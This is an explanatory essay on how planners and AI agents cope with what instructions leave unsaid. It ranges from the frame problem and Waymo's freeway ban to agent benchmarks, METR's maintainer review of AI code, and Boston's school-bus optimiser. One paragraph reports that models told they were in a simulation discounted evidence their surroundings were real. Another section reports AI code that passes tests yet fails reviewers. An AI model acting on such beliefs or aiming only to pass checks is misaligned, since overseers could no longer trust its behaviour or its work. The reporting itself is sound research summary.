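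In 1984 the philosopher Daniel Dennett told a story to show why adding more inference does not solve this problem. A robot has to rescue its battery from a room with a time bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that works out all the consequences of its actions. Its bomb explodes just after it proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, and is still listing thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore when its bomb explodes.

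Planners make the closed-world assumption that any fact missing from their lists is false and any missing object does not exist. In the same way, people conclude that no train runs at 3.10 if the railway timetable doesn't list one. The assumption is sound when somebody has made sure the list is complete.

McCarthy used an old puzzle to show how natural the assumption is. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone might propose walking half a mile to a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. Most people reject the bridge, and they are right to do so in a puzzle, but on a real riverbank it would be sensible to look for one. In the hospital, the planner had no record connecting the nurse with the dying patient, so it drew up the same roster as it would have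 for strangers.

### Technical repairs

Logicians responded to the qualification problem with non-monotonic logic, in which, unlike in ordinary logic, a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. This lets a planner work with defaults such as "a rowboat will cross the river unless something is abnormal about it". Circumscription, one form of this logic, assumes as few abnormalities as the known facts allow, so the planner treats the boat as usable until someone reports a broken oar.

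But somebody must already have written that a broken oar counts as an abnormality. If the system is told that the river froze overnight, but no rule connects ice with rowing, the default still applies. Choosing what to minimise is also hard, as Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in 1987 with the "Yale shooting problem". Somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. Assuming as few changes as possible should imply that the gun stays loaded and the victim dies. But another story has equally few changes: the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim survives. Researchers have since found versions of the logic that give the right answer.

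Another repair is replanning. The system compares its sensor readings with the plan's predictions and searches again when they differ. If the van meets a closed road, the system can delete that road from its map and find another route. Replanning makes up for many missing conditions, because the system can avoid a closed road whatever the reason for the closure. However, it uses the same action model and begins only when something the system monitors goes wrong. Nobody measures the temperature of the box, so the warm insulin would not trigger a new plan.

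Planning can also take account of uncertainty. Suppose that the van can reach the clinic in 10 minutes over a bridge or in 20 by the ring road. If the bridge is closed, the van has to turn back, and the trip takes 40 minutes. When the probability of closure is *p*, the expected time over the bridge is:

10(1 − *p*) + 40*p* = 10 + 30*p*

The bridge is the better choice as long as *p* is below one third. For longer plans, the program applies the same calculation to every state *s*:

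V(s) = min over actions a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the expected cost of reaching the goal from *s*, c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action *a*, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state *s′*. Another version, used when sensors do not reveal the true state, plans using the probability of each state the system might be in.

This method handles known risks well, but somebody has to list the states, the possible outcomes and the costs. The probabilities of the outcomes must add up to one, so an outcome that nobody listed gets a probability of zero. A designer can add one called "something else", but the planner then needs a cost for it and a response to it, and the right response depends on what has happened.

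Programs can also learn an action model by observing what actions do, so people have to write less of it. A language model needs no hand-written action model, but researchers still have to test how well it plans.

### Dreyfus, Suchman and their critics

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that no list of facts, however long, could capture what people know about the world. Many AI researchers of the time assumed that they could write this knowledge down as a large set of separate facts.

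1. A fact matters only in some context. The clinic's power cut matters if the van is carrying insulin, but not if it is carrying chairs.
2. A programmer who wants to supply the context has to write more facts.
3. Those facts also matter only in some wider context.
4. People escape this regress because they are already in a situation, with bodies, habits and concerns, so the important things stand out without anyone listing them.

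This is Kant's regress with relevance in place of rules, and the last step appeals to something close to tacit knowledge.

AI researchers replied that Dreyfus was mistaking the failures of early programs for permanent limits. Their favourite example was chess. Dreyfus had emphasised how badly computers played it in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. Two years later a program from MIT beat him, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Computers can clearly play chess well, but this does little to weaken Dreyfus's main argument, because chess is a closed world in which the rules define every legal move and outside events don't change the value of a piece.

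Machine learning is a better reply to this argument, and to the others about written rules. Hubert Dreyfus and Stuart Dreyfus recognised this in the 1980s and thought neural networks more promising than lists of facts. But they doubted that a network would generalise as people do without sharing human needs and bodies. Language models have since learned a great deal about what matters to people from text alone, which weakens the argument about bodies.

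Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, questioned the idea that a plan controls what people do. She filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system assumed that users were following a plan for the job they had chosen, and tracked their progress from events the machine could detect, such as someone closing a cover. It had no access to their conversation. When users misunderstood an instruction but their action happened to match the expected step, the system carried on as if nothing was wrong.

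In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman concluded that plans are resources for action and do not determine it. Someone about to take a canoe through rapids may study the river and decide to keep left and pass between two rocks. Once in the water, the canoeist responds to the current with whatever skill they have. The plan helps by putting the canoeist in a good position to use that skill.

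Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied in *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation* (1993) that AI programs already did much of what Suchman described. A program can hold a loose plan, perceive its surroundings and revise its next step, all by processing symbols. In their view, she had described a kind of planning, not an alternative to it. Other researchers took up Suchman's criticism. At MIT, Philip Agre and David Chapman built a program that played a video game without making plans, and argued that a plan is more like advice to a capable person than a program to execute.

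Vera and Simon are right that a machine can revise its plans, as replanning systems do. Suchman's observation still matters because a plan works in practice when whoever carries it out can fill in what it omits. A driver carrying the insulin can notice the heat and turn back. If the hospital replaces the driver with an automated van, it loses the person who was filling in those omissions unnoticed.

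### Planning with people

According to *Human-in-the-Loop Planning & Decision Support* (Kambhampati and Talamadupula, 2015), the standard view of planning assumes that somebody has described every action completely and stated every preference, that the planner has all the objects from the start, and that planning happens once. On these assumptions, planning is "a pure inference problem".

People violate each of these assumptions. A fire chief knows things about what fire engines can do that are missing from the planner's model. Users often cannot state their preferences, and goals come up in conversation, so the program has to work out what people want. The plan also keeps changing after people start carrying it out. According to Kambhampati and Talamadupula, preferences are incomplete most of the time, and knowledge of how actions work is incomplete some of the time.

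Planning in which a person and a program both contribute to the plan is called mixed-initiative planning. It drew a lot of interest in the 1990s, partly because planners were slow and needed people to guide their search. Planners then became much faster, but interest revived because speed does not supply the knowledge missing from their models. NASA's MAPGEN, which helped plan the activities of Mars rovers, modelled what the rover could do much better than what the scientists wanted. The scientists could therefore change a plan directly, and the planner treated their changes as binding.

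*Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning* (Vadlamudi, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2016) describes RADAR, a system that reverses the usual roles. Fire commanders make the plan, and the planner issues alerts and suggestions. The researchers chose this design because they thought a complete model was "very difficult" to provide, and because a person may be held responsible for the plan.

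RADAR works by finding landmarks, which are conditions that every successful plan must make true at some point. In the insulin problem, "box in van" is a landmark because the box cannot reach the clinic otherwise. For a small fire, RADAR works out that the commander must have either big or small fire engines. If the commander tries to send big engines that the station does not have, RADAR blocks the step until the commander requests more.

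But the landmarks come from the same incomplete model. If a neighbouring town would lend an engine and nobody has entered that option in the model, the program may report that the fire cannot be put out. The evidence for RADAR is also thin. Seven people answered a questionnaire, and all found the alerts relevant. Six felt in control of the planning. The seven split four to three on whether a problem should stop the plan or only produce a warning. The questionnaire did not measure whether the commanders' plans improved.

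In a 2017 MIT experiment that measured plans, reported in *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users' High-level Strategies*, Kim, Banks and Shah gave 36 people, mostly students, two problems each from an international planning competition. One problem was to route aircraft and passengers between cities, and the other was to assign observations to satellites. Each problem came in a simple form, one with quantities such as fuel, and one with actions that take time. Participants had half an hour to write a plan and describe their strategy.

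The researchers then translated the strategies into preferences that a planner could use, which took about three minutes each. "Planes should visit each city at most once" was easy to translate, but "pass by any bottlenecks" was too vague. The planner could use 53 of the 72 strategies. It penalized plans that departed from a strategy but did not rule them out, so it could still ignore a bad strategy.

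Adding a strategy reduced costs by 12.6 per cent on average on the four harder problems. On the two simplest problems, the change was small and not statistically significant. MIT CSAIL's *Adding a splash of human intuition to planning algorithms* describes the gain as 10 to 15 per cent over competition-winning planners. The average costs also include the plans that the participants made on their own. Lower costs are better, and the figures are comparable only within a row.

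| Problem | Planner alone | Planner with a person's strategy | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, simple | 53 | 52.1 | 44.7 |
| Aircraft, with quantities | 18,210 | 15,840 | 7,869 |
| Aircraft, with timing | 806 | 707 | 656 |
| Satellites, simple | 43 | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Satellites, with quantities | 199.8 | 168 | 157.8 |
| Satellites, with timing | 51 | 46 | 40.3 |

The strategies improved the planner, but the combination never beat both the planner alone and the people alone. On five problems the people did better alone, and on the simple satellite problem the planner alone found the best possible plan. People also made mistakes that a planner would not, and six of their 72 plans were invalid, probably because of slips in arithmetic. The participants were MIT students, whom Julie Shah, the senior researcher, called "the world experts in problem solving", so they may be unusually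 good at such puzzles.

The experiment gives little support to the argument that people supply missing context, because the competition had specified the problems completely. The participants helped the planner to search. This help becomes less valuable as planners improve, and the planners in this experiment date from 2011 and 2012. With RADAR, however, the commander may know something that the model omits, and a faster search would not reveal it.

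### Fewer crashes and a freeway ban

A driverless car is a planner that replans many times a second, on roads where not every situation can be listed in advance. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, and its 2026 record seems to support opposite conclusions.

Waymo's analysis covers the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. The cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covered about 50 million earlier miles and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

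On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, where they hit nothing and nobody was hurt. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were conducting a traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic behind them. After the ban, Waymo suspended its freeway rides in every city.

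Both records can be true partly because they cover different roads. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because the company had driven too few miles on them for useful statistics. The comparison also ends in June, before the November incidents.

The two records also measure different things. A crash count does not include a car that enters a closed lane and leaves without hitting anyone, however close it came to a road crew. The regulator was acting on the danger rather than on past injuries.

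Even if the analysis had included such cases, they would barely have changed an average over hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or about 182 crashes instead of 1,023 over the whole distance. If construction zones had caused ten more, the reduction would have fallen from 82 per cent to 81. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, also objects in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down rare cases.

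The same report also includes the criticism that comparing new cars full of sensors with an ageing human fleet mostly shows the value of automatic braking. But Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than people driving recent models. The advantage on ordinary streets therefore looks real. It also counts against a simple version of the argument for human judgement, because city streets are full of situations that nobody listed, and the cars still have far fewer crashes there than people do.

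Waymo had partly anticipated freeway closures. When its freeway service began in November 2025, a Waymo engineer said that construction and police activity could be different on freeways, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Designers can foresee a type of problem and still fail to cover the forms it takes.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a recall notice that Waymo filed with the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes its cars driving into roadworks. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. According to the notice, the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway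 hazards".

A planner cannot avoid a construction zone that its sensors and software have classified as open road, just as the roster could not take account of a relative whom a clerk had never entered. A planner can also have the wrong priorities, as in the example of the van and the school. If the penalty for entering a closed lane is too low compared with the penalty for getting close to another car, the planner will enter the closed lane to keep its distance from the car.

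Because the cars run the same software, they also repeat each other's mistakes. A human driver who misreads some cones usually takes one car into the roadworks, while seven of Waymo's went in on the same day. Shared software also lets one correction reach every car. Waymo updated all 3,871 affected vehicles in two weeks in June and resumed freeway rides. The update was meant to help cars recognise construction zones and respond to emergency vehicles near them, but the November incidents came after it. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the freeway restriction will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to such situations.

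None of this shows that people are safer than Waymo's cars on freeways. Human drivers crash into roadworks too. To compare them, we would need to know how often each enters a closure and how often each crashes there, per freeway mile. The figures for city streets are not enough, because freeways have different hazards and higher speeds.

Some of the remedies rely on people. The cars can already ask a remote worker to help interpret an unusual scene, and the June changes made more of this help available to cars entering construction zones. California has also adopted rules that let emergency officials close an area to driverless cars. Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, cars already inside the area must leave and no others may enter until the incident is over. An official at the scene can thus turn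 an unforeseen event into a constraint that a planner can follow, if the official has time to declare it before the next car arrives.

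## Do AI agents fill in what was left unsaid?

An official who closes an area to driverless cars gives the planner a fact it could not have worked out. An AI agent might need less of this help, because its language model learned from text that covers many facts missing from the hospital's action model, such as that heat ruins insulin. If someone asks an agent in ordinary English to get insulin to the clinic on a hot afternoon, it may arrange a cool box without being told to.

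*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model joined to a "harness", software that shows the model the relevant files and messages, carries out the actions it proposes, and returns the results so it can decide what to do next. The paper uses "work openness" to mean how much of the relevant information and rules the agent must discover during the work because nobody specified them beforehand.

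An agent can get missing information from several places. It may know from its training that insulin spoils. It may be able to learn from an email that the clinic has lost its electricity, if it looks. But if the manager promised the clinic by telephone that the box would arrive before noon, and nobody wrote that down, the agent can learn of the promise only by asking.

### Planning with nothing left out

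Until recently, many researchers doubted that language models could plan at all, even from a complete specification. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, revised 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested them on 360 new problems of eight types, such as stacking blocks and moving goods by truck. Each problem was written in PDDL, the standard planning language, and specified the same four things as the insulin problem. A separate program checked every plan.

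The researchers then replaced every meaningful name with a random string, so that "truck" and "drive" became gibberish, and ran the models again.

| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

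Scrambling the names in a problem makes no difference to a classical planner such as Scorpion Maidu, which won a section of the 2023 international planning competition, because it never uses their meaning. The language models did use it, since every model that solved any problems solved fewer with scrambled names. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only slightly fewer, though on four of the eight problem types its reasoning often identified the familiar puzzle behind the scrambled names. On the other four types it never did, and it still solved only seven fewer problems.

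Language models cannot guarantee that a plan is valid, or that they will find one if it exists, and they use far more computing power than classical planners. Their results are also uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 problems about planetary rovers, while each of the classical planners solved at least 28. But the old claim that language models cannot plan is no longer true.

An organisation can also combine the two, with a language model turning a request into a formal goal and a classical planner finding the plan. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six language models on the translation step, using goals that video game testers had written informally. All of them got more than 92 per cent right, and the best got 96 per cent. The remaining failures came from ambiguous wording and from the limits of the planner's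 own model, since no translator can express a goal that this model has no terms for.

These results show that agents can plan well when the problem is fully specified, but they provide little evidence about cases like the nurse's roster, where the specification is incomplete.

### Office work from shorter instructions

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. For 220 of these, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's result with the professional's without knowing which was which. They rated 47.6 per cent of the results from Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the test, at least as good as the professional's.

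The instructions were unusually complete. The OpenAI researchers gave the full context in each prompt and excluded tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge. They acknowledge that finding out what a task involves often takes effort in real life.

The researchers therefore ran another experiment on an earlier version of the 220 tasks, with prompts cut to 42 per cent of their original length on average. The short prompts left out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Experts graded GPT-5's work lower than when it had the full prompts, and the researchers report that it struggled most to work out the context.

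An agent can find the data by searching the files, but it cannot find a client's formatting preferences there if the client never recorded them. The experiment does not show how much each kind of missing detail contributed. It also tested only GPT-5, so it cannot show whether a person given the same short instructions would have done better.

A formula from the same study shows why a drop in quality matters to whoever writes the request. Suppose an expert lets the model try a task once, reviews the result, and does the job personally if the result is not good enough. The expected time is:

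M + R + (1 − w) × H

On average, an expert would need 404 minutes to do the job and 109 minutes to review the model's work. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, and its work beat the professional's 39 per cent of the time. If that is the chance that the model's work is good enough, and the expert does the job whenever it isn't, the expected time is 360 minutes, a saving of about 11 per cent.

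The attempt saves time only if w × H is greater than M + R, which here means that w must be above 28 per cent. A manager who writes a short request saves a few minutes, but if the omissions push w below 28 per cent, the attempt takes longer than having the expert do the job from the start. The calculation leaves out mistakes that the reviewer misses.

### Requests with hidden requirements

A reviewer can at least see a worse result. When a constraint was left unstated, the agents in *AM-Bench* usually finished the job but broke the constraint. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests for this problem with 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. Each begins with a simple request that leaves out something a reasonable user would expect. An agent asked to delete old documents to free up space should spare active projects and files that have no backup, and one asked to forward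 an email thread to a new vendor should first remove internal comments about pricing.

In one of the test's scenarios, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each.

1. The agent sees a list of the phone's functions, but not the hidden rules of the scenario or the marking scheme.
2. It pairs and connects the AirPods, which is all that the request literally asks for.
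3. If it looks at the audio settings, it finds that the sound is in stereo and strongly weighted to the right. Each listener would therefore hear only part of the recording, and one would hear it much more faintly.
4. It has to switch to mono and centre the balance.
5. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent has to start it again.

In a run the researchers published, the agent did all of this in eight actions. It had general knowledge about stereo sound from training, but it also had to check the settings.

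The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of the scenarios. It met 72.7 per cent of the requirements in an average scenario, so it often failed by missing one or two.

The 48.3 per cent comes from scenarios selected to be difficult, so it does not estimate how often agents miss what users expect in everyday use. The researchers had a program revise draft scenarios to make leading models fail, then kept only those on which at least one leading model did badly and at least one got everything right. Suppose leading models all handle 900 of 1,000 everyday requests correctly, and a test keeps only the other 100. A model that scored 48 per cent on the test would have handled about 95 per cent of the original requests correctly. These figures are invented, and the real proportion could be much higher or lower.

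The test is more useful for showing how agents fail. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which an agent met some requirements but missed others it could have discovered. Some agents acted without looking for relevant information, such as a calendar conflict. Others turned on the main feature but not the settings it depended on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary.

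The marking scheme for the AirPods has a similar omission. It requires only a centred balance, but a user whose phone plays mostly on the right may have poor hearing in the left ear. A considerate assistant would centre the balance for the podcast and restore it afterwards, or at least mention the change. Even people trying to list everything a user would expect from one small request can leave something out.

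Agents also have trouble when the relevant facts are scattered over a long task. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, contains 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. One is an expense claim in which the employee's details are in an earlier report, a new email changes the task partway through, and the records contain an inconsistency that only the user can clear up.

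When XLANG Lab ran the test, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks in full. Agents lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, and guessed when they could have asked a simulated user. They struggled most with facts they had to recover from the surroundings, and seldom had trouble with clicking or coding.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on this benchmark, against 65.7 per cent for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These two scores can be compared with each other, but not with the 20.6 per cent, which was calculated without credit for partly finished tasks.

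An agent may also have to recognise that something in its instructions is false. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of security tests in which its models, after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access, tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found that this tendency was less common in its newer models but still present.

### Code that passes the tests

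Software is good for studying unstated expectations because a change to a program has to meet two standards. Automated tests check whether it works. The maintainers, who are responsible for the program, then decide whether to merge it into the official version. They also care whether other people can read the code, whether it follows the project's conventions, and whether it will cause trouble later.

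In a March 2026 study, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured the gap between the two standards. Four maintainers of three widely used open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark built from real software problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI model had written each change.

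METR also had to allow for inconsistency among the maintainers. When it gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, they accepted only 68 per cent. METR therefore treated 68 per cent as full marks, so a model would score 50 per cent if the maintainers accepted 34 per cent of its changes.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the automated one. The tests seldom rejected valid solutions. When the maintainers looked at 31 failed changes, covering 27 problems, they found this error on only one problem.

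Some changes were rejected because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which is the clearest case of an agent missing an unstated expectation. Others were rejected because they broke another part of the program or did not fix the original problem, and tests that checked too little are partly to blame for those.

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what AI can do. Each model had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after comments. Better instructions might have prevented many rejections. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old.

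Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried to turn the maintainers' judgement into something a computer could score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks, developed with more than 20 maintainers. The maintainers wrote criteria for each task and sorted them into blockers, which would stop them merging a change, and lesser matters of quality. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many criteria it meets and their weights.

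In one task with such a criterion, the agent has to write a single function for printing warnings and use it for every warning in the program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the screen. The user sees the same text either way, so an ordinary test would find nothing wrong, but the maintainers made this a blocker. If somebody later changes the function to save warnings in a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will still go to the screen.

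An experienced programmer might feel that such code was wrong before working out why. To put this kind of knowledge into writing, each maintainer had to test their own criteria. They tried to pass with a deliberately bad solution, which exposed missing criteria, and wrote a good solution of a different kind to see whether the criteria unfairly rejected it. They also wrote four solutions of varying quality to check that the scores distinguished between them. As with the rosters at Yamanashi, the work was slow, taking more than 40 hours a task and over 6,000 hours for the whole benchmark.

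When Cognition launched the benchmark in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8 per cent on all 150 tasks and 13.4 per cent on the 50 hardest. Cognition has since revised the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, runs that use the internet unfairly, for example to look up a solution, score zero under the first revision. Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable.

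On version 1.1, smaller models' scores rose quickly. Cognition reported 64.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in late September, more than six points above its score for the previous Sonnet model, Sonnet 5. The cheaper Haiku 5.5 also beat Sonnet 5, reaching 58.4 per cent in October. The largest models improved more slowly. On the 100 hardest tasks, LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 5 at 53.4 per cent in July and Opus 5.5 at 54.6 per cent in October. Cognition's public leaderboard now uses version 2.0.

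### Is the gap closing?

The planning results give some reason to expect agents to catch up, since models went from solving no problems to solving more than the best classical planner in a few generations. The FrontierCode scores are also encouraging. Cognition keeps the tasks private, so an agent is unlikely to have memorised the answers, and a better score probably means that it has got better at working out what maintainers want. Much of what requests leave out is either general knowledge or in a file, and an agent could in principle learn the former and look for the latter.

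The improvement has not been steady. On the simulated iPhone, GPT-5 met every requirement in 44.9 per cent of scenarios, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did so in only 20.5 and 33.7 per cent. Letting models think for longer raised scores by 1.5 points at most. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter suggest that this skill depends more on what developers emphasise in training than on general ability. If they are right, it could decline when developers work on something else.

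A sceptic could also object that a test can reveal a gap only after someone has specified it. An agent can lose marks on FrontierCode for the split warning because a maintainer thought of that mistake and wrote a criterion against it. Developers can then train agents on similar criteria, and scores rise. On this view, rising scores show that agents are getting better at meeting the expectations people have written down, and nobody knows how many remain unwritten.

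The objection holds for FrontierCode and *Implicit Intelligence*, which are marked against written criteria, but not for METR's study, in which maintainers judged each finished change without a list of criteria for it. People can use tacit knowledge this way without stating it, as the head nurse at Yamanashi did. GDPval's graders also compared whole pieces of work with each other. Such judgements are less consistent, and two experts who compared the same pair of results agreed only 71 per cent of the time.

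The sceptic also asks for more than an agent needs in most jobs. A user may ask an agent to delete documents without thinking about backups, though many other people have thought about them. To serve that user well, the agent has to know what the user left out, even if somebody else could have written it down. Private tests measure this fairly, because the requirement is new to the agent even though the test's designer already knows it.

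The objection is strongest when nobody involved has thought of the problem, because neither a written criterion nor an expert's verdict will catch a danger that no expert notices. A maintainer reviewing a change may miss a fault that appears only when another company connects its own software two years later. In such cases, the evidence has to come from what happens after people start using the agent's work, as it did with Waymo's cars and the construction zones.

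Repeating METR's study with current models could help to decide between the two views, at least for the cases that experts notice. The new study would need projects that no benchmark has used and maintainers who have written no criteria. If agents are getting better at inferring expectations in general, the gap between passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers should have narrowed there too, and by much more than if they have mainly learned the kinds of expectation that benchmark authors write down.

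However well agents do, they could not close the gap completely in such a study, because maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. Some of those rejections may have been mistakes, or the result of reviewing old code without the usual tools. Others probably reflect conflicting views of what good code looks like, and even an agent that knew everything about the project could not satisfy every view.

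## Can a machine plan for what people will accept?

In Boston, disagreement among families about the school timetable stopped a plan that an optimiser had produced. Families in a city all have to live with the same timetable, whereas software maintainers who disagree about good code can still judge each change separately.

In the winter of 2016, Boston Public Schools launched a national competition for a better way to plan its bus routes. Staff were drawing the routes by hand for 125 public schools and more than 80 private and charter schools, and transport used more than a tenth of the district's budget of about $1 billion. The winning team, from MIT, was professor Dimitris Bertsimas and doctoral students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin.

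### The routes

Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe a program that works in four steps.

1. It assigns each pupil to a stop within walking distance, using as few stops as it can.
2. For each school, it draws up several alternative sets of routes, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides.
3. It chooses one set per school, so that as many buses as possible can finish at one school and go on to another.
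4. It gives each bus its list of trips for the day.

Most of the gain came from the third step, because the cheapest routes for one school can leave its buses in the wrong place for the next. The program's routes needed 530 buses, down from 650 for the hand-drawn routes. The district cautiously removed 50 buses in the first year, which saved almost $5 million, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. The 74, an education news site, reported that the program did in 30 minutes what had taken ten staff 3,000 hours. According to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, the 50-bus cut was the largest in the district's history, and the district was still using the program two years later.

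### The start times

A bus can serve three schools in a morning if they open at different times. In 1990 Boston had sorted its schools into groups starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, and promised to rotate the groups every five years, but it never did. By 2017, 74 per cent of high school students started before 8:00, although American paediatricians recommend 8:30 or later for teenagers. Students from poorer families were more likely to have the earliest starts, and elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to open later.

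The MIT team extended its planner to choose start times as well. The planner minimised a cost function that added up the district's objectives, each weighted by how much the district cared about it. The district had begun asking the community about its broad values in 2016, and four objectives came out of this: fewer high school students starting before 8:00, fewer elementary pupils finishing after 4:00, priority for schools with many special education pupils, and savings on buses to spend in classrooms. The district wanted to achieve all four equitably, and the team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs between them.

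In December 2017 the Boston School Committee, whose members the mayor appoints, voted unanimously that future start times should optimise these criteria. The proposed timetable would cut the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74 per cent to 6, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33 per cent to 15. It was also expected to provide up to $18 million for classrooms.

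Parents protested. Almost 85 per cent of the district would have had new times, according to Best Practice AI, a firm that catalogues uses of AI, and many Black and brown families would have been worse off. Slashdot's *MIT's Elegant Schoolbus Algorithm Was No Match For Angry Parents* quotes the Boston Globe from 2018: "Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer". The district postponed the plan, and K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports that the new times never took effect.

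### What went wrong

The mathematics was not at fault, since the program did very well on the four objectives. It cannot prove that its timetable is the best possible, but the parents were not complaining that a slightly cheaper one existed.

Those objectives did not include keeping changes small or avoiding very early finishes. An elementary school that opens at 7:30 and closes in the early afternoon fully satisfies "not after 4:00", but a parent who works until 5:00 then has to find several hours of childcare. The planners knew how to include such concerns, since their technical appendix explains how to penalize any departure from a school's current time and how to fit in after-school activities. *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem (2018)* describes a planner for another district, which wanted changes to be small and spread fairly.

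Adding a penalty for change would have forced the district to decide how much change matters. Suppose that a high school with 600 students starts at 7:30 and an elementary school with 400 pupils starts at 8:30, and that swapping their start times requires no extra buses. If the planner counts one penalty point for every teenager who starts before 8:00, and *d* points for every pupil whose day moves by an hour, the swap removes 600 points and adds 1,000*d*. The planner makes the swap when *d* is below 0.6. Setting *d* at 0.6 means treating a disrupted routine for ten pupils as equal in harm to an early start for six teenagers. If *d* is zero, the planner will rearrange any number of families' days to help one teenager. But a high *d* would mostly preserve the 1990 timetable, including its advantages for richer neighbourhoods.

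Consultation seems to have been the larger failure. The district asked people about values and the committee voted on criteria, but a family could not tell from "fewer high school students starting before 8:00" that its six-year-old would start school an hour earlier. People who agreed with every objective could reasonably object once they saw the times, much as the head nurse at Yamanashi objected to finished rosters. If the district had shown families several draft timetables, each with the times for their own school, it would probably have discovered the missing objectives before the vote.

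The planners, by contrast, say disagreement was unavoidable. In the district's survey, parents and staff tended to favour starts between 8:00 and 8:30, but they disagreed widely even within a single school. At one elementary school that opened at 7:30, only 17 per cent of parents preferred that time. Each extra point on the survey's satisfaction score could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that districts have no hope of satisfying most people. They add that the families' "legitimate concerns" could become further objectives in the same program, and that the district delayed the plan to allow time to adjust the weights and constraints.

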